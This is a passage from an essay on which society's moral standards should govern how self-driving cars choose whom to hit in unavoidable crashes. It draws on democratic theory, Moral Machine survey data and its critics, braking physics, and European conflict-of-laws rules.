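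The *all-affected principle* in democratic theory comes close to supplying the missing argument. It holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in Justinian's codification of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all", and illustrates it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. This gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Even if every American approved, people in the path of the storms could object that nobody had asked them.

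A firm in A that sends driving software to C is in a similar position on a smaller scale. Most contributors to Fung and Gray's volume apply the principle to companies and other organisations as well as governments, so it gives pedestrians in C a claim to some influence over what the firm does. That is a good reason not to leave the accident rule entirely to A.

The all-affected principle doesn't establish premise 2, however. It gives a say to everyone affected, while premise 2 gives the whole decision to whoever is affected most. Suppose a dam would flood 60 farms in one valley and 40 in another. The first valley has more to lose, but this hardly entitles it to decide for both.

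The principle is also about who takes part in a decision, not whether the decision is right. Everyone in C could vote on the accident rule and still choose a bad one. People with a lot at stake can be poor judges, which is why courts don't put a victim's relatives on the jury. C's residents would be choosing before they knew whom the rule would save, which should reduce the bias, but a parent of three small children could still guess which rule would suit her family.

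Who is affected also depends on the decision. The car kills the adult if it swerves and the boy if it holds its course. If only the people a rule will actually harm could vote on it, we would have to know the result before deciding who votes. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) is the best-known defence of a much wider principle. As Fung and Gray describe it, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Almost anybody might visit C one day, so almost anybody would get a vote on C's accident rule.

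*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that on this reading the principle can't draw boundaries between democratic units, as it was originally meant to. This is a difficulty for Pölzler's argument, which needs a principle that picks out C. An equal worldwide vote on C's rule would come closer to a single standard for everyone, chosen by referendum.

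### Weighing the people at the crossing

C's claim looks better if influence depends on how much each person has at stake. Fung and Gray call this the more natural interpretation, though harder to put into practice. Their example is parent–teacher associations, which are normally open to the parents and teachers of one school because the school's decisions affect them more than they affect the neighbours. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom many credit with the modern form of the principle, worried that people who pay more tax might claim more votes on how to spend it.

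An invented example shows what proportional influence would mean on the road. A city in C has a million residents, who each cross a street 2,000 times a year, and two million visitors a year, who each cross 50 times. Residents therefore make 2 billion crossings a year and visitors make 100 million. If every crossing is equally risky, residents bear about 95% of the risk, so premise 3 is true of this city.

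Premise 4 still doesn't follow. If votes are in proportion to risk, residents together have 20 votes for every one that visitors have. Suppose 51% of residents want cars to spare the young, and 80% of visitors want them to follow the signal. Sparing the young gets 10.2 votes from residents and 0.2 from visitors, or 10.4. Following the signal gets 9.8 and 0.8, or 10.6, so it wins even though most residents, who have the most at stake, voted against it.

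Premise 3 can also be false. At the same rates, an island with 10,000 residents and a million tourists a year would have 20 million crossings by residents and 50 million by tourists. If nearly all the tourists come from D, then D's population bears most of the risk on the island's roads. Under Premise 2, D's population would then decide the island's accident rule, which is the sort of outcome that people who worry about moral colonialism want to avoid.

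One could reply that each islander is at greater risk than each tourist. But if we compare individuals, we have no reason to treat each society as a single group. Someone who walks everywhere has more at stake than a neighbour who drives, and an age-based rule matters most to the young and the old. The most affected group would then be only some of C's people, whose beliefs may differ from the majority's.

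The boy has as much to lose as anyone, but he is too young to vote. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues more generally that democratic procedures are about the agency of the people, so only agents can take part. Some of those with interests at stake, such as babies, aren't agents. It concludes that we should pay more attention to the limits of permissible action than to who makes the decision. At the crossing, that would mean asking what risk anyone may impose on a child before asking whose vote decides.

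A crash can also affect people who are never near the crossing. If the visitor died, his mother in D would suffer as much as the boy's mother would if the boy died. But the visitor's mother has a much smaller chance of losing a son in C, because her son spends a week there and the boy lives there. Engineers have to write the rule before any crash, so the chance of loss seems a better measure of how affected each mother is than the grief a death would cause.

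Workers in A are a harder case. If C banned the car because of a hated accident rule, a factory worker in A might have a 1 in 100 chance of losing his job. A pedestrian in C might have a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed because of the rule. The worker's loss is smaller but 100,000 times as likely. Fung and Gray describe narrower versions of the principle that count only particularly important or fundamental interests. A version limited to life and bodily safety would exclude the worker, but choosing that version is a moral judgement on which people in A and C may disagree.

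### Those subject to the rule

The main alternative is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say to everyone subject to a government's authority. It seems to suit C well, because residents are subject to C's laws, while the visitor's mother and the factory workers usually aren't. It also fits the practice of giving each citizen one vote, whatever their stake in a particular law.

But a law about accident rules governs how a company programs its cars and requires nothing of pedestrians. Read strictly, the principle might give a vote to the engineers who have to obey the law but not to the adult whom the car hits. Its defenders can reply that residents live under C's authority as a whole, including its power to arrest them if they block the cars or smash their sensors. That reply seems fair, and it also covers the visitor while he is in C.

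Robert Goodin argues that this principle also applies further abroad than people expect. His chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) gives the example of states that claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency anywhere in the world. If C made it a crime for anyone in the world to write an accident rule for C's roads that ranks people by race, engineers in A would be subject to that law and so could claim a say in it.

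The table shows how the principles treat the people in the example.

| | All-affected principle | Weight if it depends on the stake | All-subjected principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian living in C | Included | Large, from daily exposure | Included, with an equal vote |
| Passenger from B | Included | Small here, larger when her own life is at risk | Included at most while in C |
| Visitor from D | Included | Small before the trip | Included at most while in C |
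| Visitor's family in D | Included if grief counts | Small before a crash | Excluded |
| Engineers and factory workers in A | Included if jobs or conscience count | Usually small | Excluded unless C's law binds them |

Neither principle makes C's majority the only judge. The all-subjected principle comes closest, and it does so without asking who is most affected.

### Is premise 2 a universal principle?

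A relativist who relies on premise 2 also has to say what makes it true. If it holds everywhere, whatever people believe, then at least one moral principle is universal. A relativist can accept this. Stojanovic explains that relativism is compatible with higher-order constraints on which moralities are acceptable, and that Harman left room for objective standards of this sort. She thinks the most pressing question for relativists may be whether these constraints are themselves absolute.

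If premise 2 is universal, though, the case for leaving everything else to local belief is weaker. Presumably the most affected should decide because their lives and interests matter, wherever they live. Those interests would matter just as much if a majority in C wanted a car that puts one race first. It would be strange if people's interests gave C authority over A but did nothing for the minority inside C.

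Alternatively, premise 2 might be true only for societies that believe it. Suppose most people in C think those most affected should decide, and most people in A think a manufacturer should answer to its own conscience. Premise 2 is then true relative to C and false relative to A, so the original dispute becomes one about who should decide. A further principle for choosing between the two societies would raise the same question about that principle.

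The regress would stop if almost everyone accepted premise 2. Pölzler says that most people in most societies oppose moral colonialism, which is at least close to accepting that premise. But someone can object to foreign rules on local roads without thinking that the most affected population is always the right judge. An islander would object on those terms if the tourists tried to take over.

Most people in C might believe that road safety engineers, even foreign ones, know best and should choose the rule. If C's beliefs settle what is right in C, the car should then follow the engineers from A, because C's people believe the engineers should decide instead of them.

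### Letting C decide without relativism

Universalists can also have reasons to let C set the accident rule on its own roads, so C's claim doesn't have to depend on any of this.

Goodin thinks neighbours used to have good reasons to govern themselves together. People who live near each other are likely to have more frequent, varied, deep and certain dealings with each other than with people far away. They do better if they take each other's preferences into account, and standing rules save them from negotiating every time. He argues that globalisation has made distance a poor guide to whose lives we affect.

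Being most affected is still quite a good guide to who should judge how cars behave on the road, because a car can hit only someone who is near it. A resident of C meets the cars every day, sometimes on foot or on a bicycle. She can't negotiate with each one, so she needs a rule that already applies. An engineer in A can now alter every car in C with an overnight software update. This power gives the engineer no new claim over C, but it is a reason to give people in C some control over the engineer.

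Autonomous vehicles impose a risk on pedestrians who never individually consented to it. Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, since one refusal could keep every car off the road, including those with human drivers. So a defender of consent has to infer it from something people do, or let an institution consent on their behalf.

A company in A can't consent to the accident rule for either the visitor or C's residents. If consent comes from being on C's streets, the argument works better for the visitor, who chose to come, than for the residents, most of whom would have to leave their homes to refuse. But the visitor probably didn't know that cars in C would sacrifice him for a younger person. Publishing the rule would make his consent more meaningful, though few tourists would read it. Residents, unlike the visitor, can try to change the rule through their own institutions.

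In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez suggest that a parliament could require cars to put pedestrians' safety first in most circumstances. They say this wouldn't favour one part of society over another, because anyone can walk one day and travel by car the next. People who share C's roads therefore impose risks on each other and benefit from the same rule, whereas engineers who never leave A share neither the risks nor the benefits.

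This works less well for visitors. People from C and D accept each other's rules when they visit. But if 100,000 people a year travel from D to C and only 5,000 travel from C to D, D's citizens are exposed to C's rule far more often than C's citizens are to D's.

Himmelreich argues that the behaviour of self-driving cars is a matter for collective decisions, and that moral theories and surveys can't settle it alone. He wants the debate to take account of reasonable disagreement, people's freedom to act on their own judgement, and legitimate authority. Whether someone has authority is a separate question from whether they are right. In his example, everyone might agree that eating meat is wrong and still deny that a private company has the authority to regulate it. Likewise, the firm in A could be right about the boy and the adult and still have no authority to impose its view on C.

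Rodríguez-Alcázar and his co-authors separate politics from morality more sharply. For them, a moral question is about what I should do in view of other people's interests, while a political question is about what we should do given our ends and the means available. They think the regulation of self-driving cars is political, so legislators should choose the rules that best serve their community's general ends and treat its moral opinions as facts to take into account. They want all the automated vehicles in a territory to form a single fleet under that community's rules.

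This can lead to a different car from Pölzler's. Suppose 60% of people in C think cars should spare the young. But software misjudges ages and swerving is dangerous, so cars that follow this rule would kill 12 people a year in such crashes, while cars that brake in their lane would kill 10. If saving lives is C's main aim on the road, its parliament should require braking. Pölzler's relativistic car would swerve unless the 60% changed their minds when they heard the figures. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues prefer having citizens deliberate with experts about the public good to surveying what individuals would do in a crash, and such deliberation might well change some minds.

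The political approach also doesn't determine which community "we" refers to. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues mention both the national state and the European Union as possibilities, so either Croatia or the EU might set the rules for a robotaxi in Zagreb. They also take a community's ends largely as given. They accept that a community may rank freedom well above safety, and the same reasoning would seem to let a racist community regard a racist accident rule as good politics. They allow that anyone may still condemn such a rule morally, but they think political considerations should usually come first when governments regulate these cars. A universal limit on such rules would have to come from outside the political approach.

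The argument from legitimacy also supports C only if C's institutions are legitimate. If C is a dictatorship, its ministry can keep the company's cars out, but the ministry's preference for sparing party officials has no democratic authority. The company would then have to choose between obeying the ministry and following its own estimate of what the population wants, which nobody authorised it to act on either.

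In a democratic C, these reasons together give its institutions a better claim than A's engineers or the owner from B. The reasons are weakest for the visitor from D, who shares the danger for a week and has no vote. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence without voting, for instance through a law that makes decision-makers review how their choices affect outsiders. C could require its transport ministry to estimate the risk to visitors before it approves an accident rule, and to consult the countries most of them come from. D's government could then at least object to a rule that saves C's children by killing D's tourists, though it wouldn't control C's roads.

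## Do societies differ on accident rules, and who speaks for a society?

If people in A, B, C and D all want the same thing from a car, it hardly matters whose standard it follows. The invented crossing is based on the assumption that they disagree. Most people in A and D would give priority to the signal, while most people in B and C would give priority to the boy. The largest body of evidence about real countries comes from the Moral Machine, the online survey in which the crossing first appeared.

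### Forty million choices

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by volunteers in 233 countries and territories. Each volunteer saw pictures of a car about to crash and chose which of two groups it would kill. A session had 13 dilemmas. Two tested each of six features: age, sex, fitness, social status, the number of victims, and whether they were people or pets. The thirteenth was random. The website also varied at random whether the car had to swerve, whether some of the possible victims were passengers, and whether the pedestrians were obeying the signal.

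The researchers measured how much each feature mattered by averaging over the others, which varied at random and so roughly cancelled out. For age, they subtracted how often respondents spared the older group from how often they spared the younger one. The difference was 0.49 worldwide. One of the two groups always died, so respondents must have spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%.

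Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the other results. The effect was 0.58 for people over pets, 0.51 for more lives over fewer, and 0.35 each for people obeying the signal and people of high social status. It was much smaller for fit people (0.16), women (0.12), pedestrians over passengers (0.1) and letting the car stay on course (0.06).

### Weaker preferences and reversed ones

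Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They scored each country on each of the nine preferences and used an algorithm to group countries with similar scores into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Respondents in the Eastern cluster gave much less weight to youth than the others did, and those in the Southern cluster gave it more.

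Before grouping the countries, the researchers standardised the scores, expressing each one as a distance from the average country. A country with a low score may therefore still have a strong preference. For example, if the average effect for youth is 0.5 and one country's is 0.4, that country may rank near the bottom even though its respondents spared the younger group 70% of the time.

Moral Machine scores compare countries with each other, which is easy to miss in later work that reuses them. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes scores for four countries from the Moral Machine website. The United States has 0.63 and China 0.10 for sparing the young, and Japan has 0.00 for sparing more people over fewer. According to the paper, the website gives 0 to the country with the weakest preference out of 117 and 1 to the one with the strongest.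 Japan's 0.00 means that its preference was the weakest of the 117, not that Japanese respondents didn't care whether the car killed one person or five.

The country estimates that Awad and colleagues plot for age, numbers and the signal are all above zero. Edmond Awad writes in Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass* that people in most countries agree on the direction of the preferences and differ in their strength. If a majority decides the rule for one feature, the rule changes only when the preference reverses. For example, the car will spare the younger of two otherwise similar people whether 70% or 80% of the country wants it to. Reversals are more likely for sex, because respondents preferred to spare women in nearly all countries rather than in every one.

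The crossing is harder because the boy's youth favors sparing him, while the signal counts against him. A difference in the strength of these preferences can then change who dies, as in the invented example of the Russian–Chinese border. Youth had a larger effect than the signal worldwide, which suggests that respondents would tend to spare the boy, but the averages don't show which countries would disagree. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could find the dilemmas in which a younger person crossing illegally faced an older one crossing legally, and count the choices in each country. The results for small countries would be very uncertain. If 101 people each played one session, they judged only 202 dilemmas about age, which is enough to estimate the effect of age to within about 0.12 either way. Only some of those dilemmas would have involved the signal.

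The clusters are also a poor guide to what people think about the signal, because they barely differ on it while individual countries do. Respondents in poorer countries and in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally, with correlations of about 0.3. Awad and colleagues suspect that these respondents are used to people breaking rules without being punished. If so, some of the disagreement may be about facts rather than morality. Two people could share a moral principle but judge illegal crossing differently because one thinks people in her city pay little attention to red lights, while the other's neighbours always wait for green.

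In another study, published in 2020, Awad and several of the same colleagues gave 70,000 participants in 42 countries three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the side track loops back to the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. In the third, the bystander has to push someone off a footbridge into its path. Participants in every country found the first sacrifice the most acceptable and the third the least, but the share who accepted each one varied considerably between countries.

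Countries can agree on this order and still reach opposite verdicts. If 55% of people accept the push in one country and 35% in another, the majorities disagree, even though both populations think pushing is worse than diverting. *Cross-cultural responses to trolley problems and their implications for moral philosophy* (2023) reviews the wider research and calls the evidence limited and mixed. The order of the first and third cases is fairly stable, except possibly in small-scale societies, but levels of acceptance differ, especially for the footbridge. The author thinks these differences are probably genuine moral disagreements caused by culture and institutions.

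### Who took part

Most users of the Moral Machine were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To see how much this mattered, the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the country's population by age, sex, income and education. This left the direction and order of the effects unchanged, except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers. Among 492,921 users who had filled in a survey about themselves, none of the groups the researchers compared, such as older and younger or religious and non-religious users, reversed any of the nine preferences.

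These checks are somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for whatever makes a person want to play a game about pedestrian deaths. A 60-year-old who plays it may not think like other 60-year-olds. The problem could be worse in countries where few people are online. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want. They add that the sample probably resembles the tech-savvy people who will use driverless cars first. But a robotaxi in Zagreb also has to share the road with people who will never ride in one.

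### A third answer

The Moral Machine gave players no option to treat both groups equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had produced some of its results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how manufacturers should program self-driving cars. Some participants had to choose which group to save, such as children or elderly people, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally, and most did so when the choice depended on a personal feature such as sex. With only two options, 87.7% wanted the car to save women rather than men. When equal treatment was also available, 97.9% preferred it.

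The third option didn't mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. The table shows how many people still wanted the car to favour children or the larger group.

| | Two options | "Treat equally" added | Third option reworded |
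|---|---|---|---|
| Save children rather than elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Save more people rather than fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

Obeying the law was an exception in the second study, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed it. A car that followed these American majorities at the crossing would ignore the boy's age and hold its course, whereas the Moral Machine's averages suggest that it should swerve. The form of a survey question can therefore affect who dies, as can differences between countries. The comparison is rough, because Bigman and Gray asked about one feature at a time and their participants might have made an exception for a child who crosses on red.

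In a third study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considered only the structure of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered features such as age and sex. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this wouldn't have meant that people wanted racist cars.

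In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that "treat equally" sounds good, but one could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also argued that users who thought age shouldn't count could have ignored it when they made their choices, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared.

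They also had unpublished data. After a session, users could open a page with nine sliders and show how much each feature should matter, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. More than 99% of those who saw this page moved at least one slider. Among these 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for sex and fitness, but not for age, numbers or the signal. The slider settings clearly contradicted the choices in the dilemmas only on social status. In the dilemmas, users had tended to spare executives over homeless people, but on the sliders they most often chose to treat them equally.

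Paulo and colleagues aren't fully convinced by the slider data. Each slider started at a position based on the user's earlier choices, so users had to contradict themselves to move it to the middle, and they may have been reluctant to do that. But Paulo and colleagues also think Bigman and Gray's third option is ambiguous. A car could treat people equally by ignoring who they are and staying in its lane, or by choosing at random. When one group is larger, a random choice would kill the larger group about half the time, and almost nobody in the surveys wanted to save fewer people.

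Both sets of researchers therefore have evidence that when people can state their views directly, they don't want sex, fitness or social status to count. The researchers still disagree about age. Bigman and Gray studied only two countries, so they can't show whether people elsewhere would choose equal treatment as often. If most people in A would choose it and most people in C wouldn't, that would be a real reversal, and the Moral Machine's dilemmas would not have revealed it.

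Awad also warns in Behavioral Scientist that the results aren't instructions for programmers or regulators, because the public can be biased and ill-informed. He and his colleagues want officials to know about public opinion because a country that bans cars from considering age, as Germany has, will have to explain that decision and deal with the backlash when a car kills a child.

### Braking in a straight line

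Some critics think cars will hardly ever face such choices. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that a car that can't avoid a collision should brake as hard as it can in a straight line, whoever is in front of it. The argument assumes that no other vehicle is involved and that the brakes work. Davnall considers the second assumption reasonable because brake failures are rare and a self-driving car can monitor its own brakes.

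A car uses its tyres' limited grip both to brake and to turn. If it swerves, it either brakes less and hits something at a higher speed, or skids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car travelling at 50 km/h is 10 metres from a pedestrian and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. If it brakes in a straight line, it will hit the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If it uses 60% of its grip to steer, it has about 80% left for braking, since the two forces act at right angles, and would hit somebody standing to one side at about 29 km/h. Such differences matter because, in research that Davnall cites, a pedestrian's risk of death was more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30. A skidding car may also hit something sideways, and at 30 mph about 25% of drivers die in a side impact, compared with about 3% in a frontal impact.

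A swerve could still be worth the risk if the car could determine that it would do much less harm to the people at the side. Davnall thinks it usually can't. Its sensors can't detect people behind the front row of a group, and people's ages are hard to judge from their appearance. To consider a pedestrian's health or criminal record, the car would need constant access to personal data about everyone on the street.

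If Davnall is right, the same rule is best in every country, and local moral opinion matters little in most emergencies. The argument doesn't resolve the crossing case, because the brakes have failed there. Swerving can't reduce the car's braking, and the car can use all its grip for steering, although it could still skid. Davnall also accepts that cases with several vehicles are harder. If a lorry is heading straight for the car, braking does little to soften the impact, and mounting the pavement might be safer.

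Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, criticises the dilemmas on the basis of how the car's software works. A self-driving car makes a long series of decisions with incomplete information, and its engineers may train it by rewarding good results. To train it on trolley problems, they would need to know already which answer to reward, and surveys measure only what people think. Roff would rather examine the objectives that engineers give the car.

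### Risk on an ordinary trip

Those objectives distribute risk even when nothing goes wrong, as in the earlier case of the car that passes between a cyclist and a lorry. Awad imagines comparing two car models after millions of miles. With the first, 80% of the people killed are cyclists and 20% are the car's own passengers. With the second, the percentages are reversed. The difference comes from many small decisions about position in the lane, even though no car ever had to choose between a cyclist and a passenger.

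The percentages don't show which model is better. If the first is involved in 10 deaths and the second in 50 over the same distance, the first kills 8 cyclists and the second kills 10, so even cyclists should prefer the first.

Societies could easily disagree about these trade-offs, for instance because many people cycle to work in one and hardly anyone does in another. The Moral Machine experiment offers little evidence on this. The most relevant preference it measured, for sparing pedestrians over passengers, was among the weakest and the only one that changed noticeably when the researchers reweighted the American sample. Its scenarios also involved certain deaths, not small changes in the risk of injury. Surveys like Krügel and Uhl's, which covered Germans' views on manoeuvres in everyday traffic, are more useful here, but one German survey can't show how countries differ.

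### Society, majority, moral and belief

Even with good questions and a representative sample, C would still need a way to derive a society's moral standard from the answers. Pölzler points out that his simple relativism, in which what is right depends on what the majority of a society believes is right, leaves four terms unclear.

A *society* could be a country, a region such as Bavaria, or one of the Moral Machine's clusters. Researchers often choose countries because their data is organized by country. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country in the Moral Machine data as a single voter with its own set of moral weights. The researchers generate 10,000 random dilemmas and count a country as approving a policy if the policy matches the country's preference in more than half of the dilemmas on which the country has a strong opinion. This is a convenient way to study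 collective decisions, but it leaves out everyone who disagrees with their country's average. A country can also count as approving a policy that goes against its preference in 49% of the dilemmas on which it has a strong opinion.

A *majority* could mean more than half or some larger share, such as two thirds. Pölzler adds that people may hold values they can't easily compare, such as speed and safety, and give inconsistent answers. A survey might find one majority for higher speed limits and another for fewer deaths, but none for any rule that would achieve both.

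We also can't easily tell whether an answer expresses a moral belief. Moral Machine respondents chose what the car should do. Someone who chose to save a girl may have believed that the car had a duty to save her, or may just have liked children. The relativist would count only the belief about duty, and philosophers disagree about what distinguishes moral beliefs from other attitudes.

Finally, a *belief* could be a first reaction or a view reached after careful thought. A click in an online game is probably closer to the first. If people in C would spare the boy when they answer in five seconds, but would follow the signal after an afternoon of discussion, the relativist has to say which answer counts as C's belief. Pölzler mentions that designers might also rely on data about general values such as fairness and care, but they would then have to explain what those values imply for the boy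 and the adult.

### A divided country

The first two terms can decide the result even when everyone's opinion is clear. Suppose a country has 6 million people in the north, 55% of whom support an accident rule, and 4 million in the south, 20% of whom support it. The rule then has 3.3 million supporters in the north and 0.8 million in the south, or 4.1 million out of 10 million. A majority of the north supports the rule, but 59% of the country opposes it.

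If the country is the society, its cars shouldn't follow the rule anywhere. If the regions are societies, cars should follow it in the north and drop it when they enter the south. A northerner could complain that the first option lets southerners decide what happens on northern roads, much as people in C might complain about A. But the same argument applies on a smaller scale, since a northern city might oppose the rule while a district of that city supports it.

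A two-thirds requirement would make things worse. The rule would fail in the north, and the 80% who oppose it in the south would be enough to reject it there, but neither side would have two thirds nationally. Pölzler's car would then have no dominant belief to follow, and somebody would have to choose a default.

Any threshold leaves some people overruled. With a simple national majority, the car acts against the beliefs of 4.1 million people. They may accept this if they win on other questions, but less readily if the majority gains at their expense. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly rather than the young. They think a vote in which a majority turns against an identifiable group shouldn't have a majority's usual authority. They also say that lawmakers need a way to dismiss a majority's wish to sacrifice a minority for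 dubious reasons, but don't say what it should be. A universal limit could provide one, as it would against a racist majority.

Visitors raise another question about who counts. The Moral Machine identified a respondent's country from the internet address of the device, so a German who played it on holiday in Croatia counted as Croatian. This makes it harder to learn what Croatians think, but it is arguably what a designer should do if everyone on the roads belongs to the operating society while they are there. In the divided country, the car could then adopt the rule for the summer and drop it in the autumn. If 3 million tourists arrived in August and 90% of them supported the rule, 6.8 million of the 13 million people there would support it, or 52%.

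### Changing opinions and manipulated surveys

Residents can change their minds too, and Pölzler expects this especially often while self-driving cars are new. Paulo and colleagues add that opinions may shift as traffic changes. While most cars have human drivers, people may be satisfied with self-driving cars that are simply safer, but they may judge the remaining accidents more strictly once human drivers are rare. Awad and colleagues analysed answers that visitors gave on the Moral Machine well before Verne's robotaxis carried their first paying passengers in Zagreb, and researchers were still using those answers in 2026.

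A dishonest government could get the survey result it wanted from honest answers by choosing whom to survey. Suppose officials in the divided country want the rule. If they take nine out of ten respondents from the north, 51.5% of the sample will favour it. Publishing the sample would expose this particular trick, because anyone could compare it with the census.

Biased wording is harder to prove. When Bigman and Gray's participants had two options, 96% supported cars saving children, but only 22% did when "treat equally" was added. An official could have chosen whichever question gave the preferred result and still defended it. A government that wanted to be fair could write several versions of the question, commit to them before seeing any answers, and publish them all. If the majority changed with the wording, that would be evidence that the country had no settled belief about the rule.

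### The case for asking anyway

The philosopher John Harris thinks the Moral Machine is misguided. He compares it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. In his view, public morality develops slowly through history, art and experience, and researchers can't find it by collecting quick answers to what looks like a computer game. He also thinks nobody can discuss killing innocent road users apart from the law.

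Paulo and colleagues reject this as a reason to ignore the public. Parliaments can change the law, and in a democracy they may take people's preferences into account as long as the result doesn't violate constitutional rights. A preference that conflicts with current law isn't necessarily immoral, because the law itself may be wrong. Both majorities and philosophers can be wrong too, and Paulo and colleagues cite research that found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgements less sensitive to the wording or order of cases. They argue that ignoring public opinion entirely would mean a few people imposing their morality on everyone else.

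They also note that Harris's position may commit him to universalism, which is more controversial than many people assume. The comparison with the flat earth seems to depend on it, since the shape of the earth doesn't vary with what people think. But their case doesn't require relativism. A universalist can treat a widely shared moral belief as some evidence of what is right, or think that people should have a say in the risks they live with. Similarly, Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, sees nothing wrong with trusting experts, but thinks the German commission's work should have included a chance for citizens to give their views, especially where the experts disagreed.

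This gives public opinion a smaller role than it has in Pölzler's car. Lawmakers in the divided country would treat the 59% as a reason to reject the rule, and they could look into why the south dislikes it so much. If southerners opposed it only because they wrongly believed it would cause more deaths, parliament could publish the figures and ask again before deciding.

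## How far does the law of the place already settle the matter?

If parliament asked again and the majority still wanted the rule, parliament could make it law, and cars from abroad would have to follow it too. Countries make traffic law for their own territory. A driver who takes her car from A to C has to obey C's speed limits and right-of-way rules, even if she finds them foolish. Pölzler expects the same of software, so a car built in the United States for sale in Japan will conform to Japanese law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) explicitly requires that, for approval in the EU, an automated driving system comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates.

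Those rules can change who dies even if the accident rule stays the same. In Germany a pedestrian can be fined for crossing on red, but in Great Britain doing so is usually legal. Suppose engineers in A write an accident rule that gives less weight to people who cross illegally. That rule would give the boy less weight in Berlin but full weight in London.

But traffic law mostly consists of rules for avoiding crashes. Even if C's law requires the boy to wait, it doesn't determine whom the car should hit if he doesn't wait and its brakes fail.

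### Compensation after a crash abroad

When people from several countries are involved in a crash, a court must first decide which country's law determines who pays. Many European courts use the 1971 Hague Convention on the Law Applicable to Traffic Accidents. Others use the EU's Rome II Regulation of 2007, which lets countries that had already joined the Convention keep applying it. Croatia, for example, applies the Convention, and Germany, which never joined it, uses Rome II.

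Under Article 3 of the Convention, courts start from the law of the country where the accident happened. If the car swerves in C and kills the visitor from D, and his family sues the owner from B, the court would normally apply C's law.

Article 4 makes some exceptions based on where the car is registered and where the victim lives. If the car were registered in B and the dead pedestrian had lived there, B's law would normally govern the claim, although he died in C. This exception does not apply if somebody else outside the car was involved, may be liable and lives in another country. The boy from C might be such a person, because he crossed against the signal. A passenger who lives in D and is hurt in the car would also claim under B's law, so a passenger and a pedestrian who both live in D could have their claims from the same crash decided under different laws.

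Whichever law applies, Article 7 requires the court to take account of the traffic and safety rules in force at the place and time of the accident. A court using B's law would still look at C's signals to see who should have waited.

Article 4 of Rome II also starts with the law of C, because it applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the engineers made their mistake in A. But if the person sued and the victim live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court can depart from both rules when the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country.

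Rome II and the Hague Convention can apply different countries' laws to the same accident. Suppose a woman who lives in country D keeps a car at her holiday home in country C, where it is registered. While in C, the car hits a man who also lives in D. Under Rome II, D's law governs his claim against her because they both live there. Under the Hague Convention, C's law governs it because the car is registered in C and the accident happened there. Which law applies therefore depends on which country's court hears the case.

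The 1971 Convention excludes claims against the manufacturer, and some countries, including Croatia, have joined a separate Hague Convention on product liability. Under Article 5 of Rome II, if the firm and the victim live in different countries, the court applies the law of the country where the victim lives, provided the product was marketed there. If it wasn't, the court applies the law of the country where the product was acquired, and failing that, the law of the country where the damage occurred, each on the same condition. The law of the firm's own country applies instead if the firm could not reasonably have foreseen that its product, or one of the same type, would be marketed in the country whose law would otherwise apply.

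So if the firm in A sells this type of car in both C and D, the boy's parents would sue it under C's law and the visitor's family would sue it under D's. D therefore has some influence, although its standards had no control over the car under any of the four answers. Residence matters more than the place of the accident, and which pedestrian the car hits also determines which law applies to the claim against its manufacturer.

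This could give the manufacturer a bad incentive. Suppose a death costs it €1 million under D's law and €200,000 under C's. A firm that cared only about money would rather its cars hit residents of C than residents of D.

Article 17 of Rome II requires courts to take account, as a matter of fact and as far as appropriate, of the safety and conduct rules in force where and when the event that gave rise to the liability occurred. When a driver is careless, that event occurs on the road in C, but when an accident rule is badly designed, it arguably occurs in the office in A where engineers wrote the rule, which would bring A's safety standards into the case.

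These rules select the law that governs compensation after a crash, so they don't settle what the engineers should do about the boy. The selected law may not specifically address accident rules, and the brake failure may be enough to make the firm liable whichever pedestrian the car hits.

### Germany's act

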